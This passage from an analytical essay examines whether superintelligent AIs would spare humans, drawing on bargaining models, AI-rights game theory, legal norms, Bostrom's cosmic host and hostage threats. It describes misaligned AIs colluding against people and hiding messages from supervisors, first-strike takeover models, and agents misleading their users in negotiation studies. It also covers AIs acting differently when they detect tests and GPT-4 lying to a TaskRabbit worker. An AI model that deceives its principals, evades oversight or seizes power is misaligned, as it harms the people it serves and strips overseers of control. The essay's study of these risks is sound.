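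Goldstein applies the model only to AI with roughly human-level power. He thinks it would be uninformative about a vastly stronger AI, as it is about people who step on ant hills, because the losses from fighting shrink as the gap in power grows. The formula gives the same result, since humans can keep at most 0.02% when p = 0.9999 and d = 0.0001. That is still twice the share that Shulman and Bostrom would reserve for them, but it depends on people having one chance in ten thousand of beating a superintelligence, or on the war destroying something the superintelligence wants.

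### Why the two sides might fight anyway

The deal can fail if the sides disagree about their chances of winning a war. Suppose the AI correctly puts its chance at 99%, but people think it is 70%. They expect to get 0.3 × 0.98, or about 29%, from a war, so they refuse the AI's best offer of 3%.

Goldstein expects humans and AIs to disagree unusually often about their chances of winning a war. Nobody knows how to convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into its chance of winning. There has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from, and some weapons that harm humans, such as biological weapons, may not affect machines. Some people may assume that an AI could only ever be a docile servant, and so be certain they would win. The AI could tell them how strong it is, but it would gain by exaggerating, so they would have reason not to believe it.

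A deal can also fail when both sides know the odds, if the odds are about to change. Suppose people would win a war this year with probability 60%, but from next year the AI would win with probability 99%. A war would destroy a fifth of the resources and decide who controls the rest for ten years. Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 = 4.8 years' resources to people. If they keep the peace, the AI can let them have everything this year, but from next year it could expect 0.99 × 0.8, or about 79%, from a war, so it has no reason to leave them more than about 21%. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 9 × 0.21, or about 2.9 years' resources, to people, and they do better by attacking now.

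An equal split of all ten years would be better than war for both sides, but the AI would have no reason to honour it after the first year. Goldstein mentions Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an attempt to stop a rival from becoming stronger. The rising side may also see such an attack coming and strike first.

Fearon argued that bargaining can often cope with gradual shifts in power, but AI capabilities sometimes improve in jumps, and an AI that can improve itself might jump further. Some of what people and AIs would bargain over is itself a source of power. Accepting an off-switch immediately weakens an AI, and winning the right to improve itself strengthens it, so a lasting compromise is hard to find. Goldstein suggests capping improvements in capability.

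Goldstein also worries that a war would be hard to limit once it started. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities because both have cities to lose. An AI might have no cities or civilians, and its data centres might be inside human cities. He suggests giving AI systems a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, so that the two sides would at least have a border to fight over.

Most of these dangers are greatest while humans and AIs are close enough in power for either side to think it could win. Once the AIs are far ahead, people are unlikely to start a war, but they also have little to bargain with.

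### Representation by an AI that cares

People might then do better if a superintelligence bargained for them. Suppose one AI holds 30% of the power, gets 30% of the resources, and devotes a tenth of its share to humans. Humans get 3%, the same as in the war example, even if they can't fight and have nothing to sell. If the resources are the Sun's energy output, 3% is more than 60 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth.

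The caring AI might not need to give up nearly that much to keep people alive. If the other AIs have no special interest in Earth, it could offer them a little more of some asteroid in return for leaving Earth alone. They should agree if they value that extra share more than the half a billionth of the Sun's light that Earth receives. However, they might want Earth early for its factories and launch sites, and would then demand more in return. They might also threaten people to extract concessions from the AI that cares about them.

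Another danger is that humans would depend on the caring AI's power and on its understanding of what they want. If its power fell from 30% to 1%, their 3% would fall to 0.1%. People have this problem with human representatives too, but they can dismiss a lawyer who misunderstands them.

The outcome for humans also depends on the form of the agreement. Instead of dividing resources, the AIs might build a joint successor that pursues a weighted combination of their goals. In the example, human welfare would have a weight of 3% (0.3 × 0.1), but this would not guarantee humans 3% of the resources. Suppose another goal, such as making paperclips, has a weight of 70%, and each goal's value rises in proportion to the resources spent on it, reaching 1 if all of them are. The successor would then do best by spending everything on paperclips, because moving resources to humans would lose 0.7 for every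 0.03 gained.

Humans do better if each goal benefits less and less from additional resources. For example, when value rises with the logarithm of resources, the successor gives each goal a share equal to its weight, so humans get their 3%. But an AI that wanted to protect people could not count on the other AIs' goals having such diminishing returns, so it would be wiser to insist on a fixed share.

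### Whether misaligned AIs would ally against people

Some people hope that humans could stay safe, even if no AI cares about them, by setting misaligned AIs against one another. These AIs' goals probably conflict with each other's as well as with ours, so each might help humans restrain the rest. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, an online forum post, argues that the AIs would cooperate with one another instead, and describes several ways they could.

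Very good reasoners may reason in similar ways, so each AI could predict what the others would do and rely on that prediction without discussing it. The post compares them to two criminals who know each other well. Once they have agreed to say they were at a café, each can guess what the other will claim they ate. A third suspect who doesn't know them will give a different story, though neither criminal set out to betray him.

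The AIs might also inspect one another's code, or build a joint successor like the one described above and check that it has the goals they agreed on. Humans could not take part in that agreement, because in this scenario they have not learned how to check an AI's goals. If they had, they could have built an aligned AI. AIs that work under human supervision might also hide messages in ordinary text.

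The post's main argument, which doesn't depend on any of this, is that powerful parties that hate each other often exploit weaker ones together because they can negotiate with each other much faster than with the weaker ones. In an invented example, two colonial powers arrive in a tribe's territory, and the tribe offers to lead one power's enemies into a trap. That power is interested, but it meets its rival several times before it next meets the tribe, and it reveals the offer by hinting at it to win an argument. The rival then makes an offer the tribe can't match.

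A small bribe would also do little to tempt an AI away from its partners if they could offer it much more. For example, a human supervisor might offer an AI two more paperclips for reporting a conspiracy, while another AI offers it a star system for keeping quiet.

A commenter objected that colonial powers mostly competed with one another, and that how a colonised people fared depended partly on which power it sided with. He said the Cherokee did much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot, but conceded that colonised peoples did not generally end up better off. His more important objection was that some AIs would probably be partly aligned with humans. These AIs would have something in common, whereas the fully misaligned ones would each want something different. He therefore expected the partly aligned AIs to form a natural coalition, and the others to ally against it out of necessity.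 He compared the two sides to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War.

Whether this reply works depends on how power is divided. Suppose the partly aligned AIs hold 30% of it. If the misaligned AIs all act together, they have 70% and can ignore the partly aligned ones. If the misaligned AIs are divided into two blocs of 35%, any two of the three groups form a majority, so the partly aligned AIs have a Shapley value of a third. If they devoted a tenth of that to humans, humans would get 3.3% of the total. But the two misaligned blocs can also form a majority with each other, and we can't tell from the Shapley value which pair will do so.

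The partly aligned AIs would also have to recognise one another, even though any misaligned AI that wanted to join them would claim to care about people. The partly aligned AIs might also care about different things. An AI that wants people to be happy and one that wants them to be obedient are both partly aligned in a sense, but people would not want the two to compromise.

Another commenter doubted that AIs would get the chance to conspire. Engineers can run an AI so that it keeps no memory of one request when it answers the next, which would make a conspiracy much harder. But people can take this precaution only while they still decide how the AIs run, and an AI that has to manage a long project probably needs a memory.

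### One superintelligence or many

In their draft *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether people would be safer with one superintelligence or many. Suppose each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one defeats all the rest, there is a 10% chance that the winner is aligned, whereas if a great many survive, about 10% of them will be. They tentatively prefer the second outcome, partly because humans could join coalitions, as small states do in international politics. They acknowledge that humans might also become civilian casualties of a long war between AIs.

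If an aligned AI would devote a tenth of its resources to humans, humans get the same share on average whether there is one superintelligence or many. With one, they have a 10% chance of getting 10%. With many, they get about 1% for certain, provided that power is evenly spread and nobody takes their share away. The certain 1% is much better if 1% is enough to live on.

This argument assumes that the AIs turn out aligned or misaligned independently of one another. If companies all train their systems in similar ways, or if most of the AIs are copies of a few models, the same mistake could leave nearly all of them misaligned, however many there are.

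There may not be many superintelligences. In the simplest model in *The Polarity Problem*, the first powerful AI attacks its potential rivals as soon as it can. It succeeds if planning and carrying out the attack takes less time than the runner-up's lag plus its time to prepare a defence. With an average lag of 60 days, an attack time of 6 days and a defence time of 3 days, a single winner is almost certain. With an average lag of 15 days and an attack time of 30 days, the chance falls to about 0.3%. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones, and the model leaves out the possibility that the leader would rather make a deal.

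### Experiments with AI agents that bargain for people

AI systems already bargain for people in experiments. These experiments give limited evidence about how well an AI can represent someone. They give less evidence about whether superintelligences would respect a deal, because the agents work for their users and the experimenters enforce the rules.

In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic had Claude interview 69 of its employees about what they wanted to buy or sell, and gave each of them $100. Claude agents then traded for them over a week without consulting them again. In the market whose deals the employees carried out, the agents made 186 trades worth just over $4,000 in total. One agent bought an employee a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

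Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market whose deals didn't count. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Opus 4.5, then its most capable one. People with Haiku completed about two fewer deals each. On average, for the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are about a fifth of the median price, which was $12. One broken folding bicycle went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

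The participants mostly did not notice. They rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Twenty-eight people had Haiku in one of the mixed markets and Opus in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had produced them, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 preferred the Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. The participants were volunteers from a single company, trading with colleagues for small sums, and people might look more carefully at a larger deal, such as the sale of a house.

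*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found a similar disadvantage in simulated bargaining over electronics, vehicles and real estate. It compared deals between two copies of a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, with deals in which one side used a weaker model. Weaker sellers received 9.5% less on average, and the worst received 14% less. Weaker buyers paid up to about 2% more. Some buyers' agents told the seller how much they could spend, and the seller then raised the price above retail. One weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, went over its user's budget in almost 12% of cases. These models are now old, but *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports the same pattern in simulated supply-chain contracts, where more capable models captured more of the available gains and were less likely to accept contracts that left them worse off than no deal.

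An agent can also mislead or pressure the person it represents. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models, using another model to play the user. A party whose agent could consult its user earned 13.7% more on average. But in 14.3% of games, agents misled or pressured their users, for example by reporting an offer as $52 when it was $48. If the user gave only neutral replies such as "I'll leave it to you", the extra earnings disappeared but the misconduct continued. Because the users were simulated, the experiment does not show how often real people would be fooled.

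Letting people take part may also reduce the amount there is to share. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three with different kinds of AI help. Groups gained significantly more in total only when they could hand their moves to an AI delegate. With an AI adviser, they often changed or ignored its suggestions and made worse trades. Even so, 44% of participants liked the adviser best and only 19% preferred the delegate. These findings are compatible with Pan and colleagues' result, which measured one side's earnings rather than the whole group's, because someone who keeps interfering with her agent might get a larger share of a smaller total.

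## Whether laws or norms among superintelligences would protect humans

Two superintelligences that agree to divide a continent need a way to enforce the agreement. People use property law, contracts and courts for this, and AIs might do the same. If their laws also covered humans, a woman could keep her house even if no AI cared about her and she had nothing to sell. In the sparing rule, w·h + r > c, this protection is part of r.

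The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that people should care more about whether AIs share their laws than whether they share their values. He compared the situation to choosing a country to retire to. A retiree has few skills to offer the locals and can put up with their odd tastes, but she needs them to respect her right to her savings. Hanson thought that if AIs kept the peace with people using the same laws they used among themselves, people could prosper for a long time, even in a very strange world.

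Barnett, who expects AI to eventually push wages below subsistence, makes a similar case about property. An AI that wants paperclips could get a job and buy them, which is safer than attempting a coup. Seizing people's wealth would be unpopular, just as robbing pensioners is now, and it would alarm every AI that relied on the law to protect its own plans. Because AIs also become obsolete when better ones arrive, each has a reason to oppose a precedent for robbing the old and weak.

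Suppose, for illustration, that people own 1% of everything and AIs own the rest. If the AIs seize people's share, the precedent may make each AI wonder whether it will be next, and their own property system may collapse, destroying half of what they have. They would gain 1% of everything and risk losing about 50%, so the seizure is a mistake if it raises the chance of collapse by more than about two percentage points. If people own only 0.01%, an increase of 0.02 percentage points is enough to deter the AIs, so the law, like slight kindness, protects people best when protecting them takes very few resources.

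However, the AIs might be able to rob humans without setting a precedent that worries other AIs. A rule that protects the property of every mind running on a computer would reassure obsolete AIs and leave out humans. In the 1850s, the law of the southern United States protected the property of free citizens fairly well and counted enslaved people as part of that property. The comparison with pensioners has a similar weakness, because most workers expect to become pensioners but no AI expects to become human.

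### Rights for AIs as protection for humans

The law currently gives AIs no rights, and Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that this makes violence between humans and AIs more likely. A company may delete or retrain any AI it owns, and it has good reason to do so if the AI spends some effort on its own goals. An AI that expects this has reason to resist. Police and perhaps soldiers would side with the company, so the AI also has reason to disable humans in general.

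Salib and Goldstein reduce this to a game in which each side either attacks the other or ignores it. An attack is an attempt to disempower the other side permanently, since an incomplete attack would invite retaliation. Shutting an AI down or retraining it counts as an attack. In the table, the AI's payoff comes first. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters at this stage.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
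|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI ignores | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans ignore the AI, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. If humans attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each by leaving one another alone.

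Threatening to punish the AI for attacking doesn't help, because it already expects humans to shut it down. Giving it a right not to be deleted helps only in some cases. Salib and Goldstein suppose that under such a law, humans would exploit the AI instead of destroying it. If the AI obeys, it gets a payoff of 1,500 and humans get 3,500, so it does better to obey than to fight. But this peace depends on exploitation, because an AI that humans left alone could still get 5,000 by attacking them.

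The arrangement is also fragile. If an unopposed attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no right of this kind could keep the peace. The AI would need more than 1,000 to obey, and humans would need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it to ignoring it. Together they would need more than 4,000, but only 3,999 would be available. The AI might also doubt that humans would keep honouring a right that makes them poorer, especially if they feared that the AI was growing stronger.

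Salib and Goldstein therefore propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. A contract in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other would be useless, because the victims of a breach would not be around to sue. But humans and AIs could make billions of smaller deals, such as trading computing time for a cancer drug. Both sides would gain from each deal, and an attack would end them all.

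Suppose, again with invented numbers, that peaceful trade adds 2,500 to the 3,000 each side gets from peace. Peace is then worth 5,500, while attacking a peaceful partner is still worth 5,000, so neither side has reason to break a peace it expects to last. If trade added less than 2,000, attacking would again be better whatever the other side did.

Even if trade added 2,500, a side that expects an attack should attack, because it would get 1,000 instead of nothing. Each side should stay peaceful only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If trade added 7,000, a chance above one in six would be enough. Salib and Goldstein argue that law would also help, because rules that everyone knows make it easier for each side to predict what the other will do.

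This model, like Goldstein's model of war, is meant for AIs of roughly human-level ability, with a wide margin above and below. Salib and Goldstein accept that it may not fit much stronger systems, although they think comparative advantage could keep humans useful to some superintelligences for a long time. In the model, if the AI's gains from trade fall below 2,000, it will prefer to attack even if humans would gain a great deal from peace.

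The model fits superintelligences of similar strength better, since they would have much to buy and much to fear from one another. Under the model, they would have a reason to keep contract law among themselves, but that reason would not apply to humans who have nothing they want.

### Losing property legally

AIs may also help to decide whom the law covers. ChatGPT wrote a law about water meters that a Brazilian city passed in 2023. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AIs to write, interpret and enforce much more law as they become more capable, including rules that apply to AIs themselves. An AI might relax cryptocurrency regulations that hinder its own transactions. Kolt notes that Anthropic already lists several Claude models as co-authors of the constitution that guides Claude's behaviour.

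A law can exclude people without mentioning them. Kolt suggests that AIs might set standards of care that no human could meet, such as taking precautions against an unfathomable number of risks. If every landowner had to check for ten thousand hazards a second or pay a fine, AIs would comply easily and people would lose their land to fines. The rules might also change too quickly for people to know what they were, or depend on reasoning that nobody could read. AIs could detect every breach, however small, and people trying to challenge the law could be punished before a court heard them. Kolt does not estimate how likely these possibilities are.

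He also warns that giving AIs the rights that Salib and Goldstein propose could backfire. Corporations have used their legal standing to shape the law in their own favour, sometimes in ways that harmed the public, and AIs could do the same.

Critics who doubt that voluntary trade will protect people point to orangutans, which live alongside a human society with elaborate laws and extensive trade. Orangutans can do some things better than people can, but they still have no place in the economy. A company with a valid permit can clear the trees an orangutan sleeps in without breaking any contract or taking anything that legally belongs to the orangutan. Some laws do protect orangutans, but orangutans have no say in whether those laws last.

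Humans would start from a much better position, since they own nearly everything and wrote the existing law. But the law would also let them make bad contracts. If people lost 3% of their property each year in foolish deals with cleverer partners, they would have lost half of it after 23 years and over 95% after a century. They could ask an AI to check each contract, but building one that reliably knew which deals were good for people would require solving much of the alignment problem, which relying on law was supposed to make unnecessary.

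Laws would be more likely to protect humans if AIs respected the law for its own sake. Kolt contrasts Oliver Wendell Holmes's advice to study the law as a bad man would, caring only about penalties, with H. L. A. Hart's view that people in a well-functioning legal system also use the law as a standard for judging their own and others' conduct. An AI like Holmes's bad man would look for loopholes, and humans might be unable to punish it. An AI with the attitude Hart described might honour the purpose of a law protecting people even where the wording left a gap. Kolt considers it an open question whether engineers can build such an AI. Such an AI might also be just as faithful to a law that didn't protect people.

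### Norms and domination

Superintelligences might have rules without a legislature. A *norm* is a standard that several parties expect one another to follow, and it lasts because each would lose something if the others stopped. Two fishing villages may keep to their own halves of a bay for generations because each could raid the other. *Domination* means that one party can impose a rule while losing little or nothing itself. A warden who has given a prisoner an hour in the yard every day for years can still cancel it at any time.

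Superintelligences could have a norm against harming humans, but humans would do little to uphold it. When one village raids another, the victims retaliate, but if an AI took people's farmland, another AI would have to object on their behalf. It might do so because it wanted a reputation for punishing every breach, or because it feared that an AI willing to break one rule would break others. But the AIs could also agree to drop the rule, and if one of them defeated the rest, it could change the rule whenever it liked.

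### Bostrom's cosmic host

A superintelligence that had defeated every rival on Earth might still have equals elsewhere. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) uses *cosmic host* to mean whatever beings' preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists, because it could exist in several ways. If the universe is infinite or extremely large, it probably contains many advanced civilisations. Some physical theories also imply other universes. Our world might be a computer simulation that somebody is running. There might be a god. Humans might also create a member of the host by building a superintelligence.

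Members of the host might care about places they don't control, either because they want the inhabitants to do well or because other members care. They could also influence such places without visiting them. For example, a distant civilisation might predict how our superintelligence would behave and use that prediction to decide how to treat something the superintelligence values. If the superintelligence realised this, it would have a reason to behave well.

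Bostrom suggests several ways norms could form among the members. They might come to want similar things, because sufficiently advanced societies may tend to develop in the same direction. Members that meet could develop norms as human groups do, while those too far apart to meet could predict one another's choices and adjust their own to match. Even enemies may favour a common norm, as two countries at war may both wish that someone strong enough would make them stop.

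Bostrom then gives prudential and moral reasons for a newcomer to comply. Compliance is prudent because the host may be able to help or harm the newcomer. To illustrate a moral reason, if everyone else in your sleeping compartment on a train wants the window open, you may have reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to close it. And if there are moral truths of the kind discussed earlier, older and more intelligent minds may know them better than we do. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be better than humans at working out the norms, but he thinks it may not comply for purely moral reasons unless it already has moral motives.

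The norms would not necessarily protect humans. Bostrom is more concerned with whether humans and their AIs would be good members of a larger community, and he suggests that caring only about our own species might be a kind of selfishness. He lists several ways the host might weigh its members' interests, such as one vote per person, country, civilisation, joule of energy or computing operation. Civilisations that are earlier, more powerful or have certain kinds of preferences might get more votes. He leaves open which weighting applies, and says we ought not to insist on the one that seems fairest to us.

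The choice would matter greatly to humans. Suppose the host consisted of a thousand civilisations, each using all the energy of a star like the Sun. With one vote per civilisation, humanity would have about 0.1% of the votes. If votes were proportional to energy use, humanity would have about one in 20 quadrillion, because humans use roughly 20 trillion watts and the Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much. A rule that favoured earlier civilisations would rank humans above the AIs they built, but below any older civilisation that disagreed with them. Even one vote per civilisation might not help humans if the host counted them and their superintelligence as a single civilisation and the superintelligence cast the vote.

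Humans might do better out of any resources that the norms let each member spend as it pleased, and Bostrom thinks a civilisation might have some. A superintelligence that cared about people could spend some of these resources on them, and they would not need much. Bostrom points out that most people would much rather be certain of one galaxy than have a 1% chance of a hundred.

### Treating inferiors well

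The host might also protect weak beings if its members feared being weak themselves. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the rule that you should treat your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you. The Roman philosopher Seneca had given slave owners much the same advice. A superintelligence that followed the rule would spare humans if it wanted any stronger mind it met to spare it.

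A stronger mind may not care how a superintelligence has treated weaker ones, just as a cat does not spare a mouse for being kind to beetles. A rule of kindness to weaker minds benefits those who follow it only if stronger minds reward that kindness, or if minds at every level reason so similarly that one mind's mercy is evidence of another's.

Even then, the strongest mind would get nothing from the rule if it knew it was the strongest. The second strongest could foresee this and would have no reason to follow the rule either. The same reasoning would apply to each weaker mind in turn, down to the AI deciding what to do about humans. This reasoning fails if no mind is sure that it is the strongest, and in a very large universe perhaps none would be.

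An AI that had just taken control of Earth might also be unsure whether that Earth was real. Its makers might have put it in a realistic simulation to see what it would do, or a later civilisation might be simulating such AIs to study how they behave. If so, killing the simulated people would gain it nothing outside the simulation, and sparing them might earn it a reward.

Even a small chance of being in a test seems to justify caution. Suppose sparing humans would use up a billionth of the resources an AI could otherwise have, and whoever was running the test would reward mercy with an amount equal to a thousandth of those resources. The AI should then spare humans if it thinks the chance that it is in such a test is above about one in a million.

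The main objection is that the people running a simulation might reward something else. If they were equally likely to give the same reward for killing everyone quickly, the two possibilities would cancel out. Bostrom mentions that a simulation might run only until someone in it built a superintelligence, in which case the AI's later decisions about humans would not matter.

The AI might also find out that its world was real. Kolt notes that current AI agents often recognise when someone is testing them, and behave differently when they do. An AI that suspects a test may behave better, but a more capable AI may also be better at telling when it isn't being tested. If an AI spared people only because it was unsure whether its world was real, it could wait until it was sure and then stop sparing them.

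### What the cosmic host assumes, and some early tests

Bostrom's argument about the host depends on assumptions that nobody can check yet. Other advanced civilisations would have to reason roughly as we do, coordinate over enormous distances, and have lasting preferences about places far from home. Some of those preferences would have to give us a reason to comply, and a superintelligence would have to be able to discover them.

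There are reasons to doubt each of these assumptions. Other intelligent species may be so well suited to their surroundings that they never develop anything like human reasoning. Advanced civilisations may hide from one another, or have no interest in influencing anyone. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so a civilisation that broke a norm at one edge would get no response from the other for about 200,000 years. If one civilisation were much stronger than the rest, its rules would amount to domination, and the weaker ones would have prudential reasons to obey but perhaps no moral ones. A superintelligence might also need evidence from telescopes, as well as reasoning, to learn whether a host exists.

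Around the beginning of 2026, a researcher informally tested how existing language models respond to the idea of a cosmic host. Models acting as delegates to a convention proposed amendments to a short constitution for AI systems. Another model then combined the amendments into two versions, one assuming a 10% chance that a cosmic host exists and the other 90%. The 90% version gave human welfare much less weight, as the researcher had expected.

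The researcher then gave various models these constitutions and 30 moral scenarios, many of which set the welfare of particular humans against something much larger. In each scenario, one answer favoured humans, another reduced suffering and a third followed the supposed wishes of the host. Claude Opus 4.5 strongly favoured humans, while GPT-5.1 generally chose to reduce suffering. Gemini 3 Pro was the easiest to steer and sided with the host more often under the 90% constitution. Overall, the researcher found that the models tended to give human-centred answers and that changing the constitution did not easily remove this tendency.

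Like the surveys of how models value human lives, these tests are weak evidence about superintelligence. Language models also wrote the scenarios, basing them on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous stories, much of which the tested models had probably read in training. Still, the tests give some reason to doubt that an AI would treat people better if it believed in a cosmic host, since the constitution that treated a host as more likely gave human welfare less weight.

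## People used as instruments or hostages in conflicts between AIs

An AI that gives no weight to people's interests may still have a use for them if it has a rival. It could hire people to sabotage the rival, turn voters against it, or threaten to hurt people the rival cares about. A person is a *pawn* when one side uses their actions or welfare in a contest whose aims are not theirs, and gives little weight to what they lose. This is narrower than being used as an instrument. The technicians in the earlier example, whom an AI forced to run a power station, were instruments but not pawns, because there was no contest.

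Suppose an AI pays a courier $50 to leave a sealed box at a warehouse, without telling him that the box contains a device to disable a rival's computers. If the AI would cancel the delivery on learning that the rival's guards shoot intruders, he is a badly informed employee. If it would send him anyway because another courier costs only $50, he is a pawn. His fee doesn't change this, because he agreed to carry a box, not to risk being shot.

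A conscript at least knows that there is a war. If he wants his side to win, its aims are partly his and he is not a pawn, even though nobody asked him whether he wanted to fight. He is a pawn if he doesn't care who wins and his general readily sacrifices soldiers.

Suppose an AI urges a woman to vote for a limit on its rival's data centres. If she wants the limit because the data centres are draining her town's reservoir, she is pursuing her own aim and happens to help the AI. But if the AI made up the story about the reservoir and does not care what happens to her after the vote, it is using her as a pawn.

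A willing ally understands the contest and shares her side's aims, so she is not a pawn even if she gets hurt. The hardest case for this definition is volunteers whose commander sends them to certain death as a diversion. He places little value on their lives, but they share the cause, so the definition doesn't count them as pawns, though some people would.

### Workers and legal fronts

An AI without a body needs someone else to carry parcels and repair machines. It may also need a human name on a lease or a bank account as long as the law gives AIs no legal standing. A rival can then sue the person who signed, and the police can arrest them, while the AI that directed them loses only that person's help. Letting AIs own property, as Salib and Goldstein propose, would reduce the need for such people.

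AI agents have already recruited people to do tasks, though people usually chose the goal. The best-known case is a 2023 test of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. A worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit asked the model, half joking, whether it was a robot. According to Boing Boing's *gpt 4 hires subcontractors to get around captcha* (2023), the model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and he helped it get around the captcha.

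The testers had arranged much of this. According to the record kept by ARC Evals, which ran the test, they instructed the model in its prompt to hire a human to open an account with a service that solves CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep programs out. They also gave it a TaskRabbit login. So the testers chose the goal, the method and the website, while the model wrote the messages, including the lie. The model used the worker as an instrument, but hardly in a conflict, since the only obstacle was a website's puzzle.

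In February 2026 the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his cofounder Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people. An agent can search for workers by location and skill, send them instructions and release payment when the job is done. Semafor's *ai agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reported more than 11,000 job ads, including one paying $30 an hour to count pigeons in Washington.

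Soon after its launch, RentAHuman had over 160,000 workers and only 81 agents posting jobs, according to Financial Express' *Beyond the bot*. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing. The site now advertises more than 787,000 profiles, according to RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task*, but having a profile does not mean having work.

Most of the employers also seem to be people. Liteplo said so in an interview for *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026). The article also cites an analysis of 779 listings by the researcher Iman YeckehZaare, in which 676 were labelled "human", 72 were labelled as an agent or bot, and 31 were labelled "other". Nobody outside the company can check these labels. Someone in Budapest earned $70 for holding a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job", but the employer was a Hungarian artist who wanted to try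 the site.

The clearest case of an agent acting on its own initiative is a small one. Semafor mentions an agent that people had assigned to help run a convention. It noticed that the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more, and the decision to hire someone seems to have been its own. RentAHuman's entry on the website of its investor Y Combinator also describes a laundromat managed by an AI, which the company presents as an experiment in how agents hire workers, spend money and recover from failures.

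None of these cases involved a conflict between AIs, but they show that some people will take a job without knowing what it is for. Pérez Colomé reports that someone accepted €9 to walk in slow circles in front of Porto's city hall for ten minutes and film it. The listing gave no reason. The job was probably harmless, but the worker had no way of knowing that. An AI could divide an attack on a rival into errands that look just as innocent. One person would photograph an entrance, another would collect a parcel, and a third would leave the parcel by a fence.

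RentAHuman's workers can already do some of what a legal front does. Financial Express lists tasks such as signing documents where digital signatures are not valid and collecting packages that require identification. It found no mention of insurance or worker protection on RentAHuman's site.

### Turning people against a rival

People who can vote, strike or protest are useful to an AI in a conflict because they can influence their government. The AI might persuade them, honestly or not, that its rival caused a blackout, so that they demand the government shut down some of the rival's computers.

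This can leave people worse off even if they were right about the blackout. In the earlier example, where two AIs each had 49% of the world's power, humans had a strong position only because neither AI had a majority. If a human campaign moves two points of power from one AI to the other, the winner has a majority and no longer needs the humans. The humans would have done better to collect their reward before the campaign.

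### Hostages

An AI can also use people without getting them to do anything. Suppose AI A values the safety of some group of humans at 50, and AI B does not care about them. B threatens to hurt them unless A hands over resources worth 45. Carrying out the threat would take effort and equipment that B values at 5.

| What happens | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| B makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| A pays | −45 | +45 |
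| A refuses and B carries out the threat | −50 | −5 |
| A refuses and B backs down | 0 | 0 |

If A believes the threat, it does better to pay any amount below 50 than to refuse. But B gains nothing by hurting people after a refusal, so the threat works only if A believes B would do it anyway. B might make the threat believable by building a weapon that fires automatically unless A pays, or it might want a reputation that will frighten later victims. Paying also doesn't free the hostages, so B can threaten them again.

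A could instead adopt a policy of never giving in to threats, and let every other AI verify it. B would then know that it could gain nothing from a threat and might lose 5, so it would have no reason to make one. The policy has to be very firm. If A gives in with probability q, B's expected gain from a threat it would carry out is 45q − 5(1 − q). This is positive whenever q is above 10%, so B would still expect to gain by threatening an AI that refuses 85% of the time.

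The policy leaves A worse off if B committed itself by building its automatic weapon before it learned that A never pays. A then loses 50 by refusing and would have lost 45 by paying. A can't make an exception for threateners who are already committed, because every threatener would then commit first. Let p be the chance that someone threatens A whatever its policy is. A loses 50p on average if it always refuses. If an AI that always pays is certain to be threatened, it loses 45, so refusing is better for A as long as p is below 90%. The hostages might still reasonably prefer A to pay, since paying would use A's resources to protect their lives.

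Both AIs therefore have a reason to commit themselves early, and they may do so at the same time. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AIs, gives the example of two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If commitments take time to verify, each AI may learn of the other's only after making its own. In the hostage case, A would then be bound to refuse B's demand, and B would be bound to respond by shooting.

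B has no reason to threaten these people unless some powerful agent cares about them. In the sparing rule, w·h + r > c, c is what B gives up by leaving them alone, which now includes the ransom it could have demanded. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* makes this point about AIs that infer what humans want and act on it. If such an AI controls important resources, another AI might extort it by threatening whatever violations of human preferences would be most effective, such as killing people.

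So if one powerful agent cares about humans, another may have a reason to threaten them, and the danger grows the more the first agent cares. If A valued the group's safety at only 3, B could not demand more than 3, and the threat would be worthwhile for B only if A gave in more than 62.5% of the time. An AI with the maternal instincts Hinton proposes would be a much better target than one with a trillionth of human kindness. People would not necessarily be safer if no AI cared about them, just as the children of the rich are still better off than most other children even though kidnappers prefer them.

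Hostage-taking also complicates the earlier suggestion that a caring AI could bargain for Earth by offering its rivals something better. Giving B something to mine elsewhere is a trade if B wants to mine under a city anyway, but the mine is a threat if B plans it only because A will give it something to stop. Refusing both would lose A useful deals, while refusing only threats would encourage B to draw up convincing plans for mines it doesn't want.

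### Surrogate goals

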